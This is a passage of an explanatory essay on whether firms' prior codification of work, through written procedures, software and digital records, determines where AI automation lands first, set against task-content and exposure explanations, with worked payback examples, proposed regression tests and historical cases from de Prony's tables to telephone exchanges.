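# Does prior codification of work determine where AI automation lands first?

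## What is codified work, and what is it being compared with?

In the economics of knowledge, codification means putting the way people do a piece of work, and what happened when they did it, into a form that others or a machine can use. A printed recipe, for example, codifies how to cook a dish. Firms codify work for reasons unrelated to artificial intelligence: to train newcomers, to satisfy auditors, and to keep going when someone leaves. Codification is relevant to AI and jobs because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and data and act on them, and some firms have far more text and data about their own work than others. One hypothesis is therefore that AI takes over work earliest where firms have already written the work down, moved it into software and stored its results. The rival hypothesis is that the order depends on the thinking a task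 demands, and that how much a firm has codified makes little difference.

Both hypotheses predict that AI will automate bookkeeping before plumbing, so a list of affected occupations won't show which one is right. Comparing the same job in two firms is a better test.

### One job in two firms

To pay a supplier's invoice, a firm has to check that it ordered and received the goods and that the price is right, then get approval, send the money and record the payment. Two firms can both pay their suppliers but do this work differently. Under Firm A's written rule, the clerk matches each invoice against the purchase order and the delivery note, pays if all three agree, and sends anything above a set amount to a manager. Accounting software records every match and override with a name and a date. In Firm B, invoices arrive in Maria's inbox, and she remembers that one supplier always adds freight,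 that the warehouse confirms deliveries by phone, and that the owner wants to see anything from the builder.

Firm A has codified the job in three respects. *Process standardisation* means doing a piece of work by the same explicit steps each time, here the matching rule. *Software adoption* means doing the work in computer systems such as accounting, customer or planning software. *Digital record-keeping* means storing the inputs, decisions and results as machine-readable data. The three often occur together, because an accounting package imposes steps and saves a log, but they don't have to. A clerk in 1950 could follow Firm A's rule exactly using carbon copies and a filing cabinet, without any software or machine-readable data. A graphic designer works in software all day, but no two commissions go through the same steps. Even Firm B has some digital records, in the form of years of email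 that contain the amounts but few of the reasons, because Maria settled those by phone.

Maria pays invoices in much the same way every week, but repetition alone does not codify her work. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, divided codification into building a model of the activity, creating a language for it and writing the messages. For invoices, that would mean deciding what counts as a match, naming the exceptions (short delivery, price difference) and then drafting the rule. They also suggested that once a procedure becomes repeatable, someone can break it into pieces simple enough to describe or build into a machine. Langlois (2001), in *Knowledge, consumption, and endogenous growth*, disagreed. A slam dunk is repetitive and replicable, yet nobody can write instructions that would let a reader perform one without long practice.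 Maria's job is surely closer to Cowan and Foray's case than to the slam dunk. Nobody has written it down, though someone could record most of it by sitting beside her for a fortnight.

Firm A's advantage also needs upkeep. In *No Last Mile* (2026), a theory of the market for human data, every family of tasks has a stock of codification *k*, which evolves as

*k*(next period) = (1 − δ) × *k*(now) + *g*(ℓ),

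where ℓ is the labour that goes into structuring the work, *g* rises with ℓ but at a diminishing rate, and δ is the share of the stock that goes out of date each period. Set ℓ to zero and the stock shrinks: suppliers change, the rulebook does not, and after a few years the clerks work around it. The same model gives each family of tasks a separate level of exposure to AI, so that work can be highly codified and barely exposed, or the other way round. Firm A and Firm B are then two points on a scale, and either can move.

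### The firm's procedures and the world's texts

"Codified" has a second sense, which causes a lot of confusion in arguments about AI. *Codified knowledge* is what anyone can learn from texts and formal education, whether or not a given firm has documented its own work. Textbooks explain double-entry bookkeeping, sales tax and how to match invoices to orders, and a language model trained on them can explain these topics to Maria. None of those texts mentions the owner and the builder. Firm B's process is therefore uncodified, even though the general knowledge in its field is thoroughly codified. A chemical plant might be the reverse, with strict procedures and years of sensor data for a reaction that no textbook covers.

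*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a model of what schooling and experience are worth once workers have AI, formalises half of this. Schooling gives a worker explicit knowledge *E*, practice builds unwritten knowledge, and AI of capability *A* adds a stock of codified knowledge *M*(*A*). The codified input to production is the sum *Z* = *E* + *M*(*A*), so the machine's textbook knowledge replaces the worker's one for one. The paper concentrates on the case in which codified and practice-based knowledge are complements, each worth more when the other is plentiful. In that case, more codified knowledge raises the share of output that practice earns. At Firm B, AI supplies the bookkeeping manual, so Maria's memory becomes the scarce input.

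But some of what Maria knows is common to thousands of firms. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) splits tasks that rely on unwritten knowledge into those where the knowledge is particular to one firm, and can't be learned from another firm's output, and those where it is common across firms. The AI vendor's model will codify the common knowledge over time, whatever any single firm does. The paper assumes this, and nobody has measured the split, but it fits the invoice case. A vendor's product may well give Maria the usual way companies treat a short delivery, but it won't include the owner's feelings about the builder.

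Firm-specific knowledge can be laborious to collect even where all the work is already done on computers, as in software development. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which concerns software development by AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps), locates this knowledge in experts' heads, runbooks (step-by-step operating instructions), configuration files, reports on past incidents and company policies. Extracting it may require interviewing people, studying old automation scripts and reverse-engineering undocumented workflows.

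### What nobody can write down and what nobody has

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people have and use but have not written down, or cannot. The term goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" (*The Tacit Dimension*, 1966). A carpenter driving a nail attends to the nail and is aware of the hammer only as a means of hitting it. People struggle to spell out knowledge that they rely on in this way while attending to something else. Polanyi concluded that every map, formula or rule depends on a reader who brings unspoken understanding to it, and that wholly explicit knowledge is a contradiction in terms.

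Economists found this too sweeping to work with. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) distinguished three kinds of knowledge, as Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*: knowledge that people have already articulated, knowledge that they could articulate but have not, and knowledge that nobody can articulate. They set aside the third kind as "not very interesting". They argued that whether people codify the second kind depends on the costs and benefits those people perceive. They also warned that codified knowledge can look tacit, because a group may know its manual so well that nobody opens it, leading a visitor to conclude that no manual exists.

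Langlois objected that every piece of knowledge has a part that can be codified and a part that never can, so a codebook always captures less than its users know. In practice, firms may also write down the wrong thing. Kimble cites Xerox, whose early attempts at knowledge management recorded how the company thought its people should do the work and left out what they had learned in practice, which later proved vital. A firm can therefore score well on process standardisation even if its manual doesn't describe how people do the work.

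The philosophical dispute over whether unwritten knowledge can be put into words hardly matters for invoices, because nearly all of what Maria knows could be written down. It matters a great deal for forecasts about nursing, sales or management. If the uncodified knowledge in those fields is mostly unwritten because nobody has paid to record it, more of it could be codified as doing so gets cheaper, but if much of it can't be put into words, spending more on documentation won't help with that part.

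### Task content, routine work and exposure

The rival explanation is *task content*, meaning what a task demands of whoever does it, such as reasoning, repetition, dexterity or dealing with people. Firm A's clerk and Maria do work with almost the same task content.

For twenty years the standard description of codified work came from Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), a study of how computers changed American jobs. They called a task *routine* if machines could do it by following explicit programmed rules. This included manual work, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, and information work, such as much of what bookkeepers and cashiers did. Quoting Polanyi, they called tasks nonroutine when people did not understand the rules well enough to put them into code, as with driving through city traffic or reading the handwriting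 on a personal cheque.

This definition concerns whether a task could be programmed, not whether a particular firm has written down the rules. Paying invoices is largely routine in both firms but codified in only one. Routine and codified work are not fully separate, however, because a firm can change what a task demands by reorganising it. Autor and colleagues note, following the economist Herbert Simon, that a well-controlled environment can substitute for flexibility in a machine. A machine can fit a windshield on an assembly line partly because the line presents every car in the same way. Standardising the work around a task can thus make the task routine, so later measures of task content will include some of the effect of codification.

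The routine/nonroutine distinction also dates from a time when computers needed explicit rules. Machines now read handwriting and drive through cities without anyone having spelled out how people do it. For language models, researchers instead use *exposure*, an estimate of how much of a task or job current AI could speed up or do, whether or not anyone uses it. The most influential scoring method comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). *GPTs are GPTs* had human raters and GPT-4 label 19,265 task descriptions covering 1,016 occupations from O\*NET, the US government's database of what workers do. The labels recorded whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half at equal quality, meaning that the recipient would not notice or care about the AI's help.

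| Label | What the rater judged | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Little or no time saved, or worse quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | The language model alone halves the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | The model halves the time only with additional software built on top of it | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. A job with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them E1, four E2 and four E0, has an α of 0.2, a β of 0.4 and a ζ of 0.6. Across occupations, the human ratings averaged 0.14 for α, 0.30 for β and 0.46 for ζ, so including tasks that need added software more than triples the average score. Most later work uses β, which Eloundou and colleagues took as their main measure. It gives E2 tasks half weight, which is meant to reflect the extra investment that tools on top of a model require.

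That half weight is the closest the score comes to measuring codification. O\*NET describes occupations, so an accounts clerk has the same β at Firm A and Firm B. This helps in comparing the hypotheses, because β measures task content separately from any one firm's documentation. But β does not exclude differences in codification between occupations. Exposure is higher in jobs with more routine information work and in jobs where programming is more important, and these jobs tend to have software and data already in place. A finding that highly exposed occupations adopt AI first is therefore compatible with either hypothesis.

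The scores have other weaknesses, some of which Eloundou and colleagues list themselves. The raters knew language models well but most of the occupations poorly. Human and GPT-4 β scores correlated at 0.59, so they agree fairly well but are far from interchangeable. A list of tasks may omit skills that a job tacitly requires. The labels also reflect the models of early 2023, when the rubric counted the ability to read images as added software; processing a scanned invoice would probably require less added software today. Eloundou and colleagues also did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), points out that exposure measures capture whether automation is feasible but ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely and how fast it is. The review also grades tasks by complexity,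 which exposure scores do not measure. It rates a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four dimensions: the knowledge it needs, how unclear its goal is, how far it depends on other tasks, and how much context it requires. Context means information about the case, the firm and the goal, and it is the dimension on which a firm's records can change a task's rating.

### What "first" can mean

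Suppose Maria at Firm B pastes an awkward invoice into a chatbot and asks for a polite query to the supplier. AI has reached Firm B in the sense that someone there uses it. This is *augmentation use*, because Maria works through the task together with AI. Now suppose Firm A lets an AI system match and pay everything below the approval limit, and a clerk looks only at the exceptions. This is *automation use*, because Firm A has handed the task over. We can't tell from either example how many people will work in accounts next year. Firm A might leave a junior post empty, move the clerk to chasing debts, or pay twice as many invoices with the same staff.

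AI can "land first" where workers first use it, where tasks are first handed over to it, or where employment first visibly changes, and the order of jobs may differ between the three. Codification plausibly matters least for first use, because a worker like Maria can type in the missing context. It should matter more for handover, when no worker is there to do so.

Employment is the outcome furthest removed from exposure. Autor and Thompson (2026) remark in *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides, that economists habitually equate exposure with job loss, and they explain why exposure can either raise or lower employment. If a machine takes over the expert tasks in an occupation, less skilled people can enter it, so employment rises while wages stagnate or fall. For example, the number of taxi drivers in the United States roughly tripled between 2000 and 2018 while their relative wages fell.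 If the machine takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work becomes more expert and better paid, and fewer people may do it.

Recent data show the same difference between how much AI is used and how much it affects jobs. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found in payroll records that the employment gap for young workers in highly exposed jobs had widened to 19 per cent, without widespread displacement overall. The full study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), presents such figures as early descriptive indicators, not causal estimates. In Denmark, AI's economic effects were smaller than 1 per cent, according to evidence reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

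The question is about the *adoption lag*, the time between a technology becoming able to do a task and its use for that task. If codification decides the order, Firm A should hand its invoices to AI well before Firm B, even though their clerks have the same exposure score. If task content decides it, the two firms should do so at about the same time, and both well before any firm whose work language models do badly, however good that firm's manuals are. Both explanations could be partly right, in which case the question is how many months of lag a written rule, an accounting system or a clean set of records removes, compared with the months that separate a highly exposed task from a barely exposed one.

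## Why might documented work be automated earlier, and how could that be tested?

Firm A might hand its invoices to AI sooner than Firm B for five reasons, which depend to different degrees on rules, software and records. The reasons are easier to see in two tasks at a hypothetical insurer, claims triage and account planning, because these differ more than the two firms' invoice work does. Claims triage means deciding whether to pay each incoming claim, ask for more evidence or send it to an investigator. Account planning means working out how to keep a large business client and sell it more cover over the next year. The insurer has documented triage in detail and account planning hardly at all. Suppose that language models can help with both, and that they would save more money on account planning because the people who do it cost more.

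### Five ways documentation could help

For example, without a written rule, an AI system has to guess how large a claim must be before an investigator sees it. The nearest experimental evidence concerns agent skills, which are files of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or templates, that an AI agent can consult while working. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without human-curated skills. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Natural science gained most (28.8 percentage points), while software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7) gained least, probably because models had already absorbed more of those procedures in training. Written rules therefore seem to help most when they are absent from public texts, as is usually the case for a company's own policies.

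Skills with at most three modules worked better than exhaustive bundles, so a 200-page manual may help less than its length suggests. On three of the combinations, agents that wrote their own skills before attempting the task scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skill. An agent that writes a rule from the task description alone adds no knowledge of the job and may add mistakes. The 16.6-point average gain is probably more than ordinary manuals would provide, because the team rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

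Records supply the context of the case at hand. Applying a rule such as "pay if the policy covers water damage" requires the policy, the date and the photographs, which the insurer holds in its claims system. The facts that matter for an account plan, such as that the client's finance director disliked the last renewal or that a rival has been calling, are in the account manager's head. A person can type such facts into a chatbot for one client but won't do it for thousands of claims. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) makes the related point that business tasks draw on more information than one prompt can hold, so an agent needs an outside store.

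Written rules can help AI agents more than raw records of past work. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared agents given raw logs of earlier attempts with agents given a written skill. Across 83 tasks, the skill raised success by 5.5 points and cut the text processed per task by about 34,000 tokens (the word fragments models read and write). A firm with years of logs but no written rules has something useful, but it gets more out of the logs once someone has distilled them.

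Finished cases, unlike the records of a live one, can be used to train a machine. *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) points out that machine learning does not need explicit rules, because it infers the link between inputs and outputs from examples. An insurer with fifty thousand old claims, each recorded with the adjuster's decision, can therefore train a system even if nobody has written down the rule behind those decisions. It can also run the system on last year's claims and count the disagreements before using it on live ones. The insurer can't do this for account planning, where it may have a hundred old plans in assorted formats and no way to know how a different plan would have turned out.

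*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a growth model in which doing a task produces data as a by-product. The data makes machines better at that task, and some of it spills over to similar tasks. In one version, a core of data-rich tasks automates quickly and keeps improving itself, while the rest of the economy automates only as data reaches it. In the long run, the share of tasks left to people shrinks only slowly. Because the model attaches data to tasks rather than firms, it can explain why claims triage would be automated before account planning, but not why one insurer would automate before another. Spillovers also weaken the case that better-documented firms will automate first. If a vendor trains a system on Firm A's invoices and sells it to Firm B, Firm B's poor records hold it back less.

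Logged results make it cheaper to check the machine's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write the cost of verifying a task as

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*ₕ,

where *w* is the wage of the expert who checks, *t* is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and *S*ₕ is the expert's stock of experience. A firm can hand a task over safely only if the machine costs less than the worker and checking costs less than the firm is willing to pay for it. Say a wrongly sorted claim comes back within five working days, while a bad account plan shows up when the client leaves, 250 working days later. With the same expert, the formula makes account planning fifty times as expensive to verify. That is surely too much, since a good account manager can spot some bad plans at a glance, but the direction seems right. A weekly report of reopened claims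 shortens *t*, and no such report exists for plans.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that whether work can be automated now depends on whether it is measurable, and no longer on whether it is routine. If so, a log of results matters more for automation than written rules. Checking AI output can take a lot of time. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that automating work with AI slowed people down by 17.7 per cent, largely because they had to verify and debug the results. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the figure is probably out of date, but somebody still has to decide whether the output is right.

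An AI agent can operate software through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands by which one program operates another, or by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard as a person would. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that many business applications have incomplete or inaccessible APIs. Screen-operating agents can use these applications without custom integration work, but they used to perform much worse than people. In WebArena, an early test on working copies of websites, the best agent using GPT-4 completed 14.41 per cent of tasks, compared with 78.24 per cent for people. According to *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, agents with API access did better on WebArena than agents that could only browse, and agents with both did best.

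The gap between how well agents work through the screen and through an API has mostly closed. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) report in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* that the strongest agents now do about as well either way. In their own comparison, which used navigation and image-segmentation tasks but no office work, the two routes came within four points of each other. Whether a firm runs modern software or something from 2005 therefore matters less than it did two years ago. Having no software at all still matters, because an agent cannot look up a delivery that the warehouse confirmed by phone and nobody entered.

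### What older software has already taken

Most of these advantages also helped ordinary software, which was automating documented work before AI. Firm A's accounting package may already, without AI, pay every invoice that matches its order and delivery note. The clerk is then left with short deliveries, disputed prices and duplicate bills. This work is the least standardised part of the job and is much like Maria's. AI might therefore save less at Firm A than at Firm B, even though Firm A's documentation is far better.

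*Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) finds that some occupations match many patents for digital automation but contain few tasks that suit machine learning. It raises the possibility that digital automation has already changed these occupations. The technology may instead have created new tasks in them or made their workers more productive, and the comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

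A more recent attempt uses the skill files that people write for their AI agents. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) measured how closely about 888,000 skill files from GitHub resemble the tasks of 748 US occupations. They compared the resulting index with Frey and Osborne's estimates, made before language models, of which jobs computers would take. They divided the number of occupations high on both lists by the number high on either and got 0.33, which they read as a sharp difference between the two waves of automation. But two unrelated lists that each contained half the occupations would also overlap by a third, so the result fits the view that the old estimates don't predict delegation to agents. If AI mainly took on work that computers had not, the overlap should be clearly lower than a third. The comparison is also crude, because Frey and Osborne's high-risk jobs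 include some, such as tire builder, that language models can't do simply because the work is manual.

### When does automation pay for itself?

Mechanisms that pull in opposite directions need a common unit. One simple choice is the number of years before a project has paid for itself:

years to pay back = (*C*(1 − *k*) + *F*) / *S*

*C* is the cost of codifying the task from nothing and *k* is the share that the firm has already codified, so *C*(1 − *k*) is the remaining cost. *F* is the cost of connecting AI to the firm's systems, and *S* is the yearly saving after paying whoever reviews the output. Rules, context and past cases affect *k*, and software mostly affects *F*. *S* is also a proxy for exposure, since a task that AI speeds up more will usually save more, although wages and volume affect *S* too.

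The figures in this example are invented. Automating claims triage would save 0.5 million dollars a year, and the task is 90 per cent codified. Automating account planning would save 0.8 million a year, but the task is 20 per cent codified. Codifying either task from nothing would cost 3 million, and integration costs 0.2 million for each. Triage then pays back in (0.3 + 0.2) / 0.5 = 1 year and account planning in (2.4 + 0.2) / 0.8 = 3.25 years, so triage is automated first even though it is less exposed.

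| Cost of codifying from nothing (*C*) | Claims triage | Account planning | Which goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1.0 years | 3.25 years | Triage |
| 1 million | 0.6 years | 1.25 years | Triage |
| 0.19 million | 0.44 years | 0.44 years | Tie |
| 0.05 million | 0.41 years | 0.30 years | Account planning |

The order of automation reverses once *C* falls below about 0.19 million, a sixteenth of its starting value. Below that point, integration, which costs the same for both tasks, makes up more than half the cost of automating each one, so the task with the larger saving is automated first. Forecasts are therefore sensitive to how fast AI itself makes documentation cheaper.

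Better screen-operating agents speed up both projects by making integration cheaper but, if anything, make the documented project's lead harder to reverse. The two projects tie when *C* equals 0.94 times *F*, so if these agents cut *F* to 0.02 million, *C* would have to fall to about 0.019 million before the order reversed. If *F* were zero, the order would never reverse, because the ratio of the two payback times would depend only on *k* and *S*.

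The opposing mechanism reduces the saving from automating documented work. Suppose the insurer bought a rules engine years ago that already pays the simple claims, and AI could save only another 0.1 million a year on triage. Triage would then take five years to pay back, and account planning would be automated first. The order changes when the triage saving falls below about 0.15 million, so in this example older software would need to have already achieved roughly seven-tenths of the possible saving before good documentation stopped being an advantage. The cost of checking has the opposite effect. If reviewing AI-drafted account plans cost 0.3 million a year, account planning would save only 0.5 million, the same as triage, and no fall in *C* would put it ahead.

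*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models the same decision more fully. In its model, an organisation transfers a task when the AI's risk-adjusted cost is lower than the person's. The AI's cost includes a fixed development cost spread over the number of uses, plus running costs and allowances for unreliability, regulatory breaches and reputational damage. The model has no term for codification. Risk is the main thing missing from the payback formula, and it could easily reverse the order for a task where one bad decision ends up in court. Because the fixed cost is spread over uses, volume also matters. An insurer with a tenth of the claims would save 0.05 million a year from triage and, at the same costs, wait ten years to get its money back.

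### Codification wears out

The payback formula treats codification as a one-time purchase, but *No Last Mile* models it as a stock that shrinks without upkeep. In the simplest version of that model, the stock settles at the level where yearly additions equal yearly losses, so if the decay rate doubles, the same amount of labour maintains half the stock.

The decay has three sources. A new version of the model or of the firm's tools can break a procedure that worked the week before. The cases can change, as when an insurer starts to receive claims for a kind of battery fire it has never seen. The organisation can also change its standards, perhaps because a law has changed. The paper assumes that these together destroy between 8 and 25 per cent of the stock a year. Nobody has estimated that range from data, but it helps show how much upkeep might matter.

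Suppose the insurer already maintains its existing triage rules because auditors require them, so the AI project pays to maintain only what it newly codifies. For triage, that is $0.3 million of documentation, which costs $0.02 million to $0.08 million a year to maintain and lengthens payback from 1 year to between 1.05 and 1.2 years. For account planning, it is $2.4 million of documentation, which costs $0.19 million to $0.6 million a year to maintain and lengthens payback from 3.25 years to between 4.3 and 13 years. The decay of documentation thus adds to the advantage of work that firms already document for other reasons.

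Farboodi and colleagues assume the opposite for data, which never loses value in their model. Neither assumption quite fits insurance claims, because a log of 2020 decisions survives but becomes a worse guide once the policy wording changes. If data does last longer than rules, though, good records would give a firm a more durable lead than a good manual. In *No Last Mile*, new kinds of task also arrive faster in digitised workplaces and start with almost no codification. A firm that runs on software may therefore have both more codified work and more work it has not yet codified.

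### Designing the test

The payback formula makes a prediction that data could contradict. Suppose firms approve only projects that pay back within two years. With the invented costs above, a task that is 90 per cent codified passes if it saves 0.25 million a year, while one that is 20 per cent codified has to save 1.3 million. Raising the saving from 0.2 to 0.4 million triggers adoption in the first case and changes nothing in the second. In other words, exposure should matter more where codification is high. The matching regression is

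AI use = *a* + *b*₁ × exposure + *b*₂ × codification + *b*₃ × (exposure × codification) + controls,

where each observation is one task in one firm, such as paying suppliers at Firm A. The slope of AI use against exposure, the *exposure-adoption gradient*, is *b*₁ + *b*₃ × codification. To take invented numbers again, let exposure and codification run from 0 to 1, and let *b*₁ be 10 percentage points and *b*₃ be 30. Raising exposure from 0.2 to 0.8 then lifts AI use by 6 points where nothing is codified and by 24 points where everything is. If task content alone decides the order, *b*₁ is positive and the other two coefficients are close to zero.

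Lee and colleagues come close to providing a template for this test. They regressed their index of delegation on exposure, wages and education across 681 occupations. Exposure alone explained 44 per cent of the variation. Adding wages and education, and letting the effect of wages differ by education, raised this to about 55 per cent. Among jobs that require a master's degree or more, the index fell as wages rose. Lee and colleagues suggest that such tasks may resist being specified in advance, or that professionals may be choosing when to codify their own work. The first suggestion is the codification thesis, but their regression has no measure of codification to test it. Their index is also made of skill files, which are written procedures, so it will favour work that someone can write down, regardless of which work is automated in practice. A proper test needs an outcome that doesn't depend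 on written procedures, such as the share of invoices that AI processes without a clerk.

It also needs the same occupation in many firms, so that the regression can compare claims clerks only with other claims clerks. Exposure is the same for all of them, so *b*₁ drops out, but *b*₂ and *b*₃, the coefficients that separate the hypotheses, remain.

### Moderators, mediators and confounders

If the insurer wrote its triage rules in 2015, and this helped AI's ability to sort claims lead to actual use faster than elsewhere, codification is a *moderator*. It changes how strongly exposure leads to use. The thesis is that codification has this effect, and *b*₃ measures it.

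But the insurer might have written the rules in 2025 because it had seen what AI could do with claims. Codification would then be a *mediator*, a step through which exposure leads to use. The data would show documented firms using AI more, even though the prospect of AI caused the documentation. Holding codification fixed would also hide part of the effect of exposure. The remedy is to measure codification before firms could have anticipated language models, say in 2021. The three conditions can also affect one another. A firm that standardises its work may find software more worth buying, and AI can then act within that software. If a regression includes both, the coefficient on standardisation leaves out any effect that standardisation had through software. That is fine for estimating a manual's direct effect, but not its total effect.

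A *confounder* here is something that affects both codification and AI use, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Firm size is the obvious one. Large firms write more down because they have more people to coordinate, and they adopt AI sooner because they can spread its fixed cost over more output. Suppose there are 100 large firms, 80 of them well documented, and 100 small firms, 20 of them well documented. Half of the large firms and a tenth of the small ones use AI, regardless of documentation. Then 42 of the 100 documented firms use AI, compared with 18 of the 100 undocumented ones, and firm size accounts for the whole 24-point gap.

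The regression should include an exposure × size term as well as firm size itself. Without that term, *b*₃ will pick up the effect of size if adoption rises more steeply with exposure at larger firms and those firms also have more documented work. The same applies to the other confounders.

Management quality is harder to control for because few datasets measure it. Firms that keep good records may also be better at finishing projects, whether or not the records help. Comparing tasks under the same managers in one firm, such as triage and account planning, removes most of this problem, but it requires a measure of codification for each task, not just for each firm. A change in record-keeping imposed from outside would be a better test still. If a country made electronic invoicing compulsory above some level of turnover, researchers could compare firms just above and just below the threshold,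 which would be similar in most respects except their records.

Education can bias estimates of codification's effect in either direction. Staff with degrees probably write more down and try chatbots sooner, which would exaggerate the effect. But in Lee and colleagues' data, the jobs with the highest educational requirements had less delegation than other jobs with the same exposure. A control that assumes AI use rises steadily with schooling would overestimate AI use in these jobs, which may have the least codified work.

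### Exposure scores that already contain codification

The regression separates exposure from codification only if the exposure score does not already measure codification, and some scores do. The clearest case is the 2018 measure by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who scored occupations for their "suitability for machine learning". Crowd workers rated work activities on a five-point scale against 23 statements. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) reprints most of them. At least seven describe codification or something very near it:

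- people can specify the inputs and outputs in machine-readable form;
- a computer records the task information, or could;
- feedback on success is immediate;
- the task is highly routine and frequent;
- rules can describe it;
- each instance resembles the others, in ways that someone can measure;
- the actions follow a very specific order.

According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the 23 statements carry equal weight. If one occupation scores a single point higher than another on each of these seven and the same on the rest, its overall score is 7/23, or 0.30, higher. The standard deviation across all occupations is only 0.11, so a modest difference in codification can move an occupation by nearly three standard deviations. A regression that used this score as exposure would attribute effects of codification to task content, and would leave too little variation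 to estimate *b*₂ and *b*₃. Several statements concern whether people *could* describe or record the work, so the score is closer to codifiability than to what any one firm has codified. The score is therefore less of a problem when comparing the same job across firms than when comparing different jobs.

A newer index has the same difficulty. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) scores tasks on how feasible it would be to train AI on them by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and feedback. Its eight dimensions include whether someone can verify the result, how dense the feedback is, whether the relevant information is observable and whether the work is accessible through APIs. These overlap heavily with the mechanisms above. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76 out of 100, and insurance claims clerks are in the top ten, at 70. Lee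 and colleagues compared three AI exposure measures with their delegation index, and this one correlated best (0.56, against 0.26 for a measure of actual chatbot use). That may be because it captures capability better, or because both it and the skill files are skewed towards codified work.

The score by Eloundou and colleagues, which is based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, is the safer choice, but it depends on which model does the rating. When Yin and colleagues applied the same rubric with three newer models as raters, average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, note that the raters disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix thinking with physical work. Noise of this kind can bias the test as well as make it less precise. If the regression measures exposure badly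 and codified jobs tend to be truly more exposed, it will attribute part of the effect of exposure to codification, making codification look more important than it is. Anyone running the test should repeat it with several scores and distrust a result that appears with only one.

### What would refute the thesis

The thesis would fail if *b*₂ and *b*₃ were both close to zero in a comparison of the same tasks across firms, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a lag of more than a few months. Firm A and Firm B would then have handed over their invoices at about the same time. The comparison has to use codification measured before language models arrived, and its outcome has to be handover rather than first use, because codification should matter least for first use.

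A negative *b*₂ would also refute the thesis as a forecast, because it would mean that documented work is automated later. It would not show that the five mechanisms are false, since older software might already have achieved the savings. One could test this by checking whether, among tasks that no earlier software had touched, the documented ones were automated first.

The three conditions should enter the regression separately, because the thesis could hold for one and fail for the others. If only records mattered, firms could prepare for automation by keeping their logs, without worrying about manuals. If only software mattered, the thesis would reduce to a claim about integration costs, which agents that operate software through its on-screen interface are already lowering.

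## Did earlier machines take over standardised work first?

The best test of the thesis compares the same task across many firms, but nobody collected that kind of data on older machines, so the historical test is rougher. If standardisation decides the order, earlier machines should have taken over standardised work before other work, and perhaps with a shorter delay once they were able to do it.

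### Arithmetic as factory work

In the 1790s the French government commissioned new logarithmic and trigonometric tables from the engineer Gaspard de Prony. The English mathematician Charles Babbage described the project in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). De Prony had read Adam Smith on the division of labour in pin-making and decided to make logarithms the same way. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight skilled calculators worked out starting values and laid out the sheets. Sixty to eighty others filled in the sheets. Nine-tenths of them knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting, and according to Babbage they made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

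They needed so little because de Prony used the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, for example, have differences of 3, 5, 7 and 9, each 2 larger than the one before. Adding 2 to 9 gives the next difference, 11, and adding 11 to 25 gives the next square, 36. Anyone who can add can continue the list without knowing what a square is.

Babbage's difference engine, which he began designing in the early 1820s, was meant to mechanise these additions and leave the choice of formulas to mathematicians. This order fits the thesis. The written procedure also helped to suggest the machine, since Babbage cited de Prony's tables when he argued for building it. The timing fits much less well. Babbage never finished the engine, and Georg and Edvard Scheutz, who built a working one in the 1850s, found only two buyers. In 1938, well over a century after de Prony, a work-relief project in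 New York began hiring clerks, eventually about 450 of them, to compute mathematical tables from worksheets. Because the project existed to provide jobs, its managers had little reason to replace the clerks with machines quickly.

Herman Hollerith borrowed punched cards from the Jacquard loom of 1801 for the machines that the US census used from 1890. A clerk punched each person's age, sex and birthplace as holes in fixed positions, and the machine counted the holes. Counting was the most standardised part of the job, and the machine took it over first. But offices then needed people to punch, sort and check the cards. Autor and colleagues note that office technology before the computer sharply increased the demand for routine information work, which is partly why the number of clerks grew so fast in the nineteenth century. So a machine can take over one standardised step and leave people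 with more standardised work than before.

### Why did telephone exchanges take so long?

Telephone operators are a harder case for the thesis. Few office jobs in the era of manual exchanges can have been more standardised. When a light on the switchboard showed that a caller was waiting, an operator asked for the number and plugged a wire into the right socket. Large exchanges split this work between "A" operators, who took the caller's request, and "B" operators, who completed the connection. At peak times, an "A" operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000.

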